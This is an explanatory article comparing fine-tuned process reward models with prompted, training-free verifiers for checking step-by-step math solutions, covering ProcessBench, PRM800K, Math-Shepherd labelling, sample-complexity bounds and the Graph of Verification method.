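# Training-free verifiers and fine-tuned process reward models: labelled data, adaptability and accuracy

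## The two kinds of verifier and how they are compared

Language models answer hard questions by writing out steps, and a verifier is a model or procedure that automatically judges whether those steps are correct. Researchers build verifiers in two main ways. They can fine-tune a language model (continue its training) on solutions whose steps someone has marked right or wrong, which gives a process reward model (PRM). Or they can instruct an existing model to check the work without further training, which gives a training-free verifier. Developers use both kinds to filter out bad solutions, pick the best of several attempts, and provide rewards when training other models. The choice between them depends mostly on how much the labels improve accuracy and whether a verifier trained on one type of problem still works on another.

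A small example shows what there is to check. A 200-litre tank is 16/64 full. How much water does it contain? A model might write:

1. The tank contains 16/64 of 200 litres.
2. Striking out the 6 above and below the line turns 16/64 into 1/4.
3. A quarter of 200 is 50, so the tank contains 50 litres.

The final answer, 50, is correct, but step 2 is invalid. Its method happens to work here, but it would turn 13/39, which equals 1/3, into 1/9. An outcome check passes the solution because 50 matches the answer key, while a step check finds the error in step 2.

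Solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step are common. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured both wrong answers and wrong steps on grade-school problems. One of their models, rewarded only for right final answers, got 23.5% of the answers wrong, and 19.8% of its right answers rested on at least one wrong step. The second figure is a rough estimate, ranging from 7.9% if both human raters had to spot the mistake to 31.7% if only one did. Such solutions are more common on harder problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a wrong step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to Olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

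### Process reward models

An outcome reward model gives a whole solution one score, while a process reward model (PRM) scores every step. A PRM takes the problem x and the solution so far, y₁ to yₜ, and outputs a number rₜ between 0 and 1, usually read as the probability that step yₜ is correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a version of GPT-4 to predict a label after the last token of each step, so that a single pass over the solution yields all the scores. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, replaced the output layer that predicts the next word with a small one that produces a number.

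Training requires step labels. Write cₜ = 1 if step t is right and cₜ = 0 if it is wrong. The usual training objective, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, is the cross-entropy loss, summed here over the steps of a solution:

L = −Σₜ [ cₜ log rₜ + (1 − cₜ) log(1 − rₜ) ]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given step. A correct step adds 0.11 to the loss if the model scores it 0.9, and 2.30 if the model scores it 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss, so confident mistakes have the most influence.

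Labels often stop at the first wrong step, because "correct" has no clear meaning after that point. For example, the arithmetic in step 3 of the tank solution is sound, but it uses an unjustified fraction. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore labels a whole solution with a single number, the position of its first error. If the solution has no error, the label is one position past the last step.

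A second ambiguity, which causes more trouble, is that developers use "PRM" for two kinds of model. Some estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate the chance that a solution continued from that step will reach the right final answer. Step 2 of the tank solution is excellent by the second standard, since 1/4 leads directly to 50. The difference becomes apparent when developers combine step scores into one score for the solution.

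Suppose a PRM gives the three tank steps 0.98, 0.15 and 0.97. The solution then scores low by the product (0.14) or the minimum (0.15), but high by the last score (0.97). Lightman and colleagues used the product, which they read as the probability that every step is right. Using the minimum instead made little difference in their tests. When choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem, their PRM found a right answer for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. However, the product penalises longer solutions. Ten correct steps scored 0.95 each have a product of only 0.60.

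Zhang and colleagues found that the last score works best for PRMs that estimate the chance of success. Each score already estimates whether the final answer will be correct, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty several times. For PRMs trained on step correctness, the ranking of the methods was reversed. There is still no settled convention for combining scores. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs trained as yes-or-no classifiers and the minimum for PRMs with other kinds of score.

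### Verifiers with no further training

A training-free verifier uses an existing model without changing its weights. The simplest kind is a prompted verifier, often called LLM-as-a-judge. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, gave general models a problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs, and asked which paragraph contained the earliest error. The model may reason at length before it answers. Other training-free methods add a procedure around the model. *Graph of Verification*, for example, splits a solution into blocks and checks them in order.

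"Training-free" means that whoever builds the verifier does no training. The underlying model has still been trained extensively, sometimes on a lot of mathematics and perhaps on grading mathematics too. Lightman and colleagues, for example, first trained the base models for their reward models on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, roughly a third of which was material on grading critiques. Someone who later prompted such a model to act as a verifier would be relying on that earlier training. For most commercial models, outsiders can't tell what the training data contained.

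Training a model on mathematics does not necessarily make it better at checking. On ProcessBench, the general model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2, while the mathematical model Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored 45.5.

### ProcessBench and first-error F1

Those two scores, like much of the evidence on this subject, come from ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Of these, 400 are for grade-school problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each are for problems from three harder collections, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. By design, half of the solutions reach the right final answer. Some models break the line after every clause and others hardly at all, so Zheng and colleagues had another model redivide the text into logically complete steps.

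Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution, with a reference solution to consult. Wrong calculations, invalid deductions and misused concepts counted as errors, as did missing justifications that affected validity. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30% of solutions. The remaining solutions are probably easier to judge, so benchmark scores may somewhat overstate how well every verifier performs.

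The verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. A PRM scores each step and reports the first one that falls below a threshold, which is 0.5 in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example. For PRMs whose scores have no natural midpoint, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result on the GSM8K part of the benchmark, which gives those PRMs a small advantage.

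Two accuracies come out of this. One is the share of wrong solutions in which the verifier finds the exact first error; the other is the share of correct solutions that it leaves alone. First-error F1 is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, prompted to judge the MATH solutions and answering once per solution, left 95.6% of correct solutions alone and found the first error in 33.3% of wrong ones. So

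F1 = (2 × 95.6 × 33.3) / (95.6 + 33.3) = 49.4

The ordinary average of the two figures would be 64.5. The harmonic mean is used because it stays close to the lower figure. A verifier that approved everything would be right on 40.6% of the MATH cases but would have an F1 of zero. The scoring is also strict. If the verifier rejects a wrong solution but points to step 5 when the first error is in step 4, it gets no credit, so 33.3% does not mean that the model approved the other two thirds of the wrong solutions.

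Published scores also depend on how many times a model judges each solution. The same model's score rises from 49.4 to 53.1 when it judges each one eight times and the most frequent verdict is used. In Zheng and colleagues' main results, the open prompted models all use eight votes, whereas the PRMs they are compared with run once. The overall ProcessBench score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on its four parts.

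### Best-of-N selection

In the older test of a verifier, a generator model writes N solutions to a problem, the verifier scores them, and researchers check whether the highest-scoring solution has the right final answer. The natural baseline is majority voting, which picks the most common final answer among the N solutions and needs no verifier.

Best-of-N and first-error F1 can rank the same verifiers in opposite order. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from one base model on different sets of labels. One set came from an automatic procedure that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and another was PRM800K, human step labels collected by OpenAI. They had each PRM choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on each problem in seven tests.

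| | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM with automatic labels | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| PRM with human labels | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Majority voting | 66.2 | – |

The PRM that is far better at finding errors is slightly worse at picking answers, and neither beats majority voting. This is partly because there is little room to differ. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 74.7% of problems, so even picking perfectly would beat majority voting by only eight or nine points, and a one-point gap is weak evidence of a difference.

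The larger reason is that best-of-N looks only at final answers. A verifier gains nothing by rejecting the tank solution for its bad second step, and may lose a point if the solution it prefers ends in a wrong number, while overlooking the step carries no penalty. On the ProcessBench cases with a right answer and a wrong step, Zhang and colleagues found that every PRM they tested, except the two they released, caught fewer than half on average. In practice, four widely used PRMs had become outcome checkers, since the same study found that they gave their lowest score to the final step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

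Best-of-N is a reasonable test for someone who only wants more right answers, but someone who marks proofs or homework should look at how well a verifier finds the error. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also recommends matching the measure to the use. However, results on one measure are weak evidence about results on the other.

Prompted verifiers are harder to use for best-of-N selection, because a verifier that judges five of eight solutions "correct" leaves a tie. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of breaking such ties with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Ranking solutions by the share of steps the model approved gave 65.5% on the same seven tests. A knockout tournament, in which the model compares solutions two at a time, gave 66.6%.

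### The case for each

The argument for training-free verification consists of three claims. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the first two in *Graph of Verification*, though they accept that trained verifiers are effective.

Human labels are expensive, partly because even experts often disagree about where an error is. In ProcessBench, the first three annotators agreed on the error's position in only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions that contain one, even though they had advanced mathematical training and access to the reference solutions. Automatic labels are much cheaper, but the table above shows that training on them can leave a verifier worse at finding errors.

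Some trained verifiers also become less useful as models and tasks change, though the figures here do not show that all of them must. The 7B PRM that Zhang and colleagues released beat majority voting when it chose among solutions by a 7B generator, 67.6% to 66.2%, but fell just short with a 72B generator, 69.9% to 70.2%. Changes in difficulty can also hurt performance. Skywork-PRM-7B, an open PRM, dropped from an F1 of 70.8 on grade-school solutions to 21.0 on Omni-MATH. Age and training may not explain that drop, because a PRM of the same size trained on human labels and a prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both fell by about 24 points, from 68.2 to 44.3 and from 76.2 to 52.2 respectively.

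The remaining claim is that existing models already judge well enough, which depends entirely on the model. In the original ProcessBench tests, prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 5.1, while OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering, scored 87.9, well above every PRM. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available. Liu and colleagues conclude from a wider set of studies that the ability to judge closely follows the ability to reason. If so, a prompted verifier improves whenever a better model comes out, without anyone having to label data.

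The one counterargument is that supervision still gives higher accuracy on the task it covers. The cleanest evidence comes from testing the same model before and after fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 on ProcessBench as a prompted verifier, even with eight votes, and 56.5 in a single run after Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on PRM800K. On the MATH part, the share of first errors it found rose from 14.8% to 48.0%, while the share of correct solutions it accepted fell only from 96.8% to 90.1%. In the experiments in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, a PRM that Qwen had trained with step labels on a large scale still had the best overall ProcessBench result.

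The two sides are partly discussing different choices. Labels clearly improve a given model, but a user can also choose another model. Prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 61.2 without labels, beating the fine-tuned 7B PRM's 56.5, though this requires eight runs of a model ten times the size.

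## What step labels cost and what they add: PRM800K, Math-Shepherd and Qwen's reward models

The 7B model that scored 56.5 in that comparison was trained on PRM800K's human step labels. Later developers have mostly replaced human labellers with automatic procedures, which can label far more solutions. The results vary widely, partly because some of these procedures measure something other than whether a step is correct.

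### Labels from people

To build PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had people read solutions to MATH problems, all generated by a model derived from GPT-4, and mark each step positive, negative or neutral. Labellers stopped at the first negative step. Neutral covered doubtful cases, such as a step that was technically valid but misleading. Zheng and colleagues counted neutral as correct when they trained on these labels. The labellers produced 1,085,590 labels, of which about 800,000 went into the training set. The training labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly eleven labels per solution.

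Labelling random solutions would have wasted much of this effort, since a PRM learns little from an error it can already detect. So Lightman and colleagues repeatedly retrained a PRM on the labels they had so far and used it to choose which solutions to label next. They favoured solutions with a wrong final answer and a high PRM score, because the PRM must have missed an error in those. They estimated that this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient, based on a smaller experiment in which their best PRM replaced the human labellers.

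When choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem, the finished PRM reached the 78.2% accuracy given earlier, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the PRM's lead over the outcome model was larger, 72.9% to 63.8%.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, though. The outcome model had at least ten times as many, sampled at random, while the PRM had solutions selected to fool it. The smaller experiment removed this difference by attaching both kinds of label to the same solutions, and step labels still gave better results. This is good evidence that step labels are better than outcome labels for training a verifier, but the study did not include a prompted verifier, so it doesn't show whether training is better than prompting.

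Human labels also become more expensive as problems get harder. The ProcessBench annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, which slowed them down and made their work worse. Even after giving them reference solutions, Zheng and colleagues needed all five annotators for 26.6% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions in the benchmark, compared with 12.1% of those from GSM8K.

### Labels from final answers

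Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, took people out of the process. Their method needs only problems with known answers. It cuts a solution off after some step and has a second model, the completer, finish it N times. If k of the N continuations reach the right answer, there are two ways to label the step:

soft label = k/N

hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, and 0 if k = 0

Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation, because it estimates a probability from random samples.

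A coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and the problem is to find its original price, which is £100. Suppose the completer runs eight times from each of three possible first steps, and eight times from the bad second step of the tank solution.

| Step | Valid? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £80 is 80% of the original price | Yes | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| The discount was 20% of £80, or £16 | No | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
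| If the price was p, then p² − 0.2p² = 80p | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strike out the 6s to turn 16/64 into 1/4 | No | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first step gets the right hard label. The £16 mistake is labelled good because the completer recovered from it once, perhaps by starting again. The equation in p is true but unhelpful, and it is labelled bad because the completer never reached the correct answer from it. The tank step gets full marks on both scales because 1/4 is the right fraction, however the model arrived at it. Running the completer a thousand times would not fix the tank step's label, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the chance of success, which really is close to 100%. Wang and colleagues explicitly define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer.

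More samples can make hard labels less accurate. If the completer has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, that step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 34% for N = 4, 57% for N = 8 and 81% for N = 16. Wang and colleagues checked hard labels against 160 GSM8K steps they had labelled by hand. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and less accurate at higher N, which they attributed to false positives. Correct steps on hard problems can also be mislabelled. If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a correct step, all attempts at N = 8 fail 43% of the time, and the step gets a 0.

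The method uses a lot of computation. The Math-Shepherd data contains about 440,000 solutions, with eight continuations from each step. If each solution had six steps, that would be about 21 million continuations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the expense but say it is well below the cost of human labelling.

Given 256 attempts per problem by a LLaMA2-70B model, Math-Shepherd's PRM picked a right answer for 44.5% of the problems in a 500-problem MATH test, against 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data and to using data from models like the one under test, whereas PRM800K contains only GPT-4's solutions. It probably also helped that Monte Carlo labels measure the chance of reaching a right final answer, which is what best-of-N selection depends on.

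Developers still use these labels where a program can check the final result. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies them to writing software tests. It labels most steps by comparing the success rate after the step with the rate before it, so a step that sharply lowers a high success rate can get a 0 even if a few continuations still succeed. A manual check of 450 step labels led to corrections in 46, about 10%.

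### Comparing the sources

Zhang and colleagues, on Alibaba's Qwen team, also began with Monte Carlo labels but got disappointing results. To find out why, they ran the comparison of automatic and human labels described earlier, which also included the Math-Shepherd data and a model judge. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted to check every step of the same 860,000 solutions they had labelled by Monte Carlo estimation. The scores below are first-error F1.

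| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The human labels gave the best average with the fewest samples. They also generalised best to Olympiad problems, although they cover only MATH. The two PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels did well on school problems and badly on hard ones. The one trained on Qwen's data accepted only 54.4% of correct Omni-MATH solutions, as one would expect if many sound steps in its training data were wrongly labelled 0. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 95.0% of correct solutions but found the first error in only 4.0% of wrong ones.

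Solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step are the most direct test of whether a PRM has learned to judge a step's correctness or the chance of reaching the right answer. ProcessBench includes 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data caught 1.2% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K caught 28.2%.

Zhang and colleagues then combined their two automatic labelling methods, keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge's labels agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filtering reduces training time but not labelling, because both methods still have to be run on every solution.

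The filter probably works because a completer's lucky recovery from an error and a judge's misreading will not often occur at the same step. In the tank solution, Monte Carlo estimation would label all three steps correct and a competent judge would reject step 2, so the filter would drop the solution. This removes an example of a subtle error from the training data, but it also keeps the PRM from learning that the error was acceptable.

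Hard and soft Monte Carlo labels gave much the same results on 3 million unfiltered solutions, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering reduced these to 1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues argue that soft labels mark down correct steps because the rest of the problem is difficult. They also tried stricter hard labels, which required more than one success in eight, and the results got worse as the threshold rose. This is a little surprising, since one lucky recovery can easily hide an error, but marking correct steps as wrong apparently did more harm.

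Using a model as the labeller makes the distinction between the two kinds of verifier less clear, because the resulting PRM is partly a copy of a prompted one. The judge scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted directly with eight votes, while the 7B PRM trained on its unfiltered labels scored only 46.5. But the 7B PRM that the team eventually released, which was trained on filtered labels, scored 73.5. A small model can therefore do better at this task than the much larger model that helped label its data.

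Models now label steps outside mathematics too. In *PRO-Step* (2026), the reasoning model QwQ-32B labels the steps of a system that searches for documents before answering a question. Human reviewers of 50 runs agreed with 84% of its labels. A frontier model also audited the labels separately. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, it agreed with QwQ-32B at 0.82 on answers, 0.52 on searches and only 0.12 on intermediate reasoning. However, reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, and whether a step added useful new information, which the models were asked to judge, is subjective.

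Monte Carlo labels and Qwen's filter both need problems with known answers, which many subjects lack. *ScalePRM* (2025) avoids this need by having a model check each step several times and combining the verdicts. Formal tools are another option. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier for proofs in ordinary language with help from the proof checker Lean, and describes an earlier system, FoVer, that took its labels from the provers Z3 and Isabelle. Cheap labels can also produce a poor PRM. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a PRM trained on pseudo-labels (labels inferred without annotating the steps) had a very low F1 on ProcessBench.

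### The same models with and without fine-tuning

Qwen released two PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a 72B version, each fine-tuned from the Qwen math model of the same size. Comparing each PRM with its original model, given only a prompt, shows most clearly what fine-tuning adds.

| Model | First errors found, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions accepted, Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
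| 7B, prompted | 6.9% | 88.0% | 19.9 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 55.2% | 83.0% | 73.5 |
| 72B, prompted | 19.0% | 96.3% | 45.5 |
| 72B, fine-tuned | 64.8% | 78.8% | 78.3 |

Fine-tuning added 54 points at 7B and 33 at 72B, even though the prompted models had the advantage of eight votes. Most of the improvement comes from finding errors, because the untuned models approve nearly everything. False rejections rose more in the larger model, which rejected 21% of correct Omni-MATH solutions after fine-tuning, up from 4%.

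The mathematical models are a low baseline, however. Qwen's general models of the same sizes scored 32.6 and 61.2 when prompted. The PRM beats the better untuned model at each size by 41 and 17 points. These gains are still large, but the one at 72B is about half the gain in the first comparison.

The benefit also shrinks as the model grows. Fine-tuning cut the 72B mathematical model's lead over the 7B one from 26 points to 5. If that pattern continued, labels would help a stronger model even less, though two model sizes are limited evidence. Both PRMs also scored below o1-mini, which reached 87.9 without any labels from the user.

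Another reason for some caution is that the Qwen team created both ProcessBench and the PRMs. Human annotators located the errors, so the team could not simply set answers that suited its models. But the two prompted models in the table wrote 768 of the benchmark's 3,400 solutions, and models from the same series wrote solutions for the PRMs' training data. The PRMs may therefore do less well on solutions in an unfamiliar style.

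### How many labels a verifier needs in theory

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ask how many labels would guarantee a good verifier. They call a problem and its step-by-step solution a trace, and assume a set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. The learner sees m random traces, each with its first wrong step marked, and picks any candidate that gets all of them right.

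What they call a simple verifier must then judge new traces from the same source. As on ProcessBench, it has to identify the exact first error or report that there is none. It may be wrong on at most a fraction ε of traces, and the learning procedure may fail to produce such a verifier with probability at most δ. For a finite set of |H| candidates, this many labelled traces is enough:

m = (1/ε) (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

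A candidate with an error rate of at least ε is correct on one random trace with probability at most 1 − ε, and on m in a row with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them is correct on all m traces is at most |H| e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

With a million candidates, an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, m is 369. With a billion candidates, it rises only to 507. For infinite sets of candidates, Balcan and colleagues replace ln |H| with d log T, up to a constant factor. T is the maximum number of steps, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. Longer solutions add little to the requirement because it grows with the logarithm of T.

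The formula requires far more traces for a language model, which represents an enormous set of candidates. Seven billion 16-bit weights have 2^(112 billion) possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 78 billion, which puts m at more than a trillion traces. PRM800K has 75,000 solutions. Fine-tuning presumably succeeds with so few because the model can already do a good deal of mathematics, which the formula does not take into account.

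The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct and that new traces come from the same source as the training traces. Monte Carlo labels with an error rate of 14% break the first assumption, and a solver that retries until the verifier accepts its work breaks the second. Retrying is a problem even if the source stays the same. If a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of faulty traces, a solver that submits 20 independent faulty attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

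Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger "trustable" verifier. On all but a fraction ε of problems, it must accept every solution in a gold-standard set and reject every faulty one, including any that a solver devises to fool it. Learning one requires the complete gold-standard set for each training problem and a finite list of possible steps. Nobody has to label errors, because any step that departs from all the gold-standard solutions counts as wrong, even if it is mathematically valid. The formula for m still holds, but m now counts problems.

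Those conditions are hard to meet with ordinary written mathematics. If a step is ten tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible steps, and the learner in the proof must treat nearly all of them as wrong continuations at every point in a solution. Many problems also have far more correct solutions than anyone could list. Suppose instead that the learner sees one random correct solution per problem, and that the verifier may reject a fraction η of correct solutions but may never accept a faulty one. The sufficient number of examples is now

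m = (1/(ηε)) (|H| ln 2 + ln (1/δ))

The formula now contains |H| itself in place of the logarithm. For a million candidates, with η at 10% and the other values unchanged, m rises from 369 to about 139 million.

Balcan and colleagues prove that, for some sets of candidates, every method needs a number of examples proportional to |H|. In their worst case, each candidate rejects a different batch of traces and accepts all the others, so a correct example eliminates at most one candidate. Sets with more structure need fewer examples. If the candidates differ only in which of n axioms they allow, there are 2ⁿ of them, but the number of examples needed grows in proportion to n.

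## Graph of Verification: checking a solution block by block without training

A developer without step labels can still try to improve an existing model's checking by changing how much it judges at once. The prompted verifiers described so far read a whole solution and name the first wrong step. Fang and colleagues argue that this gives the model too much to attend to, so it overlooks local mistakes. Their method, Graph of Verification (GoV), has the model check one part of the solution at a time.

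### How the method works

GoV treats a solution as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each node is a statement, and an arrow from one statement to another means that the second relies directly on the first.

Fang and colleagues' examples include a faulty answer to a GSM8K problem in which Mario wants snowshoes for his six sled dogs, at $12 a pair.

| Statement | Relies on |
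|---|---|
| P1. Each dog has four legs | The problem |
| P2. Mario has six dogs | The problem |
| P3. A pair of snowshoes costs $12 | The problem |
| C1. There are 6 × 4 = 24 legs | P1, P2 |
| C2. Mario needs 24 pairs | C1 |
| C3. The cost is 24 × $12 = $288 | P3, C2 |

The error is in C2. A pair covers two legs, so Mario needs 12 pairs, at a cost of $144. The method looks for such errors in four stages:

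1. Sort the statements so that each one comes after everything it relies on. Ten orders satisfy this here, since P1 and P2 can swap places and P3 can go anywhere before C3.
2. Group neighbouring statements into blocks. Each block should be a complete unit, such as a paragraph or a lemma in a proof.
3. Ask the model whether the first block is correct, then the second, and so on, each time supplying earlier material that has already passed.
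4. Stop at the first block the model rejects and report it as the first error. If every block passes, accept the solution.

In a single pass, the model approved the whole snowshoe solution, including the claim that each pair covers one leg. When it checked one paragraph at a time, it accepted the first two and rejected the third because "pair" normally means two.

### Block size and context

The user has to choose the size of the blocks and how much earlier material the model sees. A block can range from one statement to the whole solution, in which case GoV becomes an ordinary single pass. Smaller blocks make it easier to locate an error precisely, but they require more model calls and a text that can be divided cleanly.

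The context can be minimal, containing only what the block directly relies on, or inclusive, containing everything that has passed verification so far. For example, a shop buys 4,000 gallons of milk at $3.50 a gallon and returns the sour milk. The solution calculates the full bill of $14,000 before the refund. The refund depends only on the price and the number of gallons returned, so a minimal context would leave out the bill. This removes a distraction, but a person or a program has to pick the premises, and the model may reject a sound step if one is missing.

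Fang and colleagues recommend single statements and minimal context for formal material, and paragraphs with inclusive context for ordinary prose.

Earlier methods mostly tried to give the verifier as little context as possible. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had GPT-3.5 judge 50 valid and 50 faulty GSM8K solutions in a single pass. It accepted 98% of the valid ones but caught only 4% of the faulty ones. They suspected that irrelevant premises were distracting it, so they had the solver number its statements and cite the ones each step used. The verifier then received only the cited statements. This method works only if the solver writes in the required format.

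*SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) removed that restriction. The model identifies a step's purpose and the information it uses, redoes the step without seeing the original, and compares the two results. On 100 multiple-choice problems, GPT-3.5 judged solutions with 55.0% accuracy when it read them whole. Splitting them into steps and judging each one directly raised accuracy only slightly, to 57.2%, while redoing and comparing the steps raised it to 66.7%.

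The closest competing method to GoV is PARC, from *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025). A model first picks the smallest set of earlier steps, called premises, that is enough to verify the current step. It then checks the step's calculations in isolation and its logic against the premises. If a step is sound in itself but relies on a faulty one, PARC labels it an accumulation error. It finds these errors by tracing the graph that links steps to their premises.

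Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on 607 solutions labelled by OpenAI's o1-preview. On GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-72B classified steps with 80.6% accuracy using PARC and 63.1% using the full context. Some of that gain comes from the rule for accumulation errors, because the full-context model had to identify these errors without it. With Llama-3.1-70B on wrong GSM8K solutions, PARC raised accuracy from 12% to 57.5% on accumulation errors and from 60.9% to 75.3% on ordinary errors. Only the improvement on ordinary errors would help much on ProcessBench, where the task is just to find the first error.

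PARC also made models reject more correct steps. For Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on correct GSM8K solutions fell only from 100% to 96.4%, but for Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 91.9% to 65.4%.

Fang and colleagues think PARC's weak point is premise selection, which they consider unreliable in ordinary prose. Mukherjee and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. Qwen2.5-7B found only 63.5% of the premises in GSM8K solutions, yet giving it the reference premises left its accuracy unchanged at 69.7%. On MATH, reference premises raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy by only about two points. The reference premises came from o1-preview and may contain mistakes, but missing premises do not appear to be PARC's main problem.

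### The number triangle

Fang and colleagues first tested GoV on number triangles, a task with an obvious structure. Each row of a triangle contains the sums of neighbouring pairs in the row above, until one number is left. A triangle that starts with eight four-digit numbers takes 28 additions. They generated 500 triangles of each size, each with a 50% chance of having one digit changed in one of its sums. GoV checked each addition in a separate call that contained only that addition. The table gives the first-error F1 of Qwen2.5-72B.

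| Starting numbers | Additions | Single pass | GoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 93.3 | 97.9 |
| 6 | 15 | 46.3 | 98.1 |
| 8 | 28 | 49.5 | 98.1 |

The model can evidently add, but it becomes unreliable when it has to check 15 or more sums in one response. The single-pass prompt included an instruction to examine each equation, and the model appeared to do so in its written reasoning, but its verdicts were still poor. Separate calls fixed this almost completely for the 72B model. The 7B model improved less, from 51.5 to 70.7 with eight starting numbers.

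However, the task suits the method unusually well, because each sum can be judged alone and the errors are always in the addition. If the solver had copied a number wrongly from the row above, checking only the current equation would miss the mistake. The errors are also artificial, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that models judge solutions with inserted errors more accurately than solutions with naturally occurring ones. In practice, a few lines of code could check the sums perfectly without a language model.

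The result also depends on the model. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran GoV on the same task with Llama-3.3-70B. GoV's score fell from 99.4 with two starting numbers to 46.6 with eight.

### Results on ProcessBench

For ordinary mathematical writing, Fang and colleagues used three of the four parts of ProcessBench, leaving out Omni-MATH, the hardest. They treated each paragraph as a block and gave the model the problem and all the paragraphs that had already passed.

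The graph is barely used here, because the model receives the paragraphs in the order they were written. In the triangle test, the program that generated the sums also provided the structure. Fang and colleagues leave automatic graph construction to future work, so their experiments support checking a solution in pieces but provide little evidence on whether the graph itself helps.

The baseline in Graph of Verification is a single pass by the same model. The table also includes Zheng and colleagues' results for the same models with eight votes, which is a fairer comparison because both voting and Graph of Verification use several calls. All scores are first-error F1.

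| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single pass | 47.3 | 34.6 | 32.7 |
| | Eight votes | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 |
| | GoV | 58.0 | 55.0 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Single pass | 59.8 | 49.4 | 35.9 |
| | Eight votes | 65.6 | 53.1 | 40.0 |
| | GoV | 78.1 | 72.7 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Single pass | 75.6 | 60.7 | 48.9 |
| | Eight votes | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 |
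| | GoV | 80.3 | 75.2 | 62.2 |
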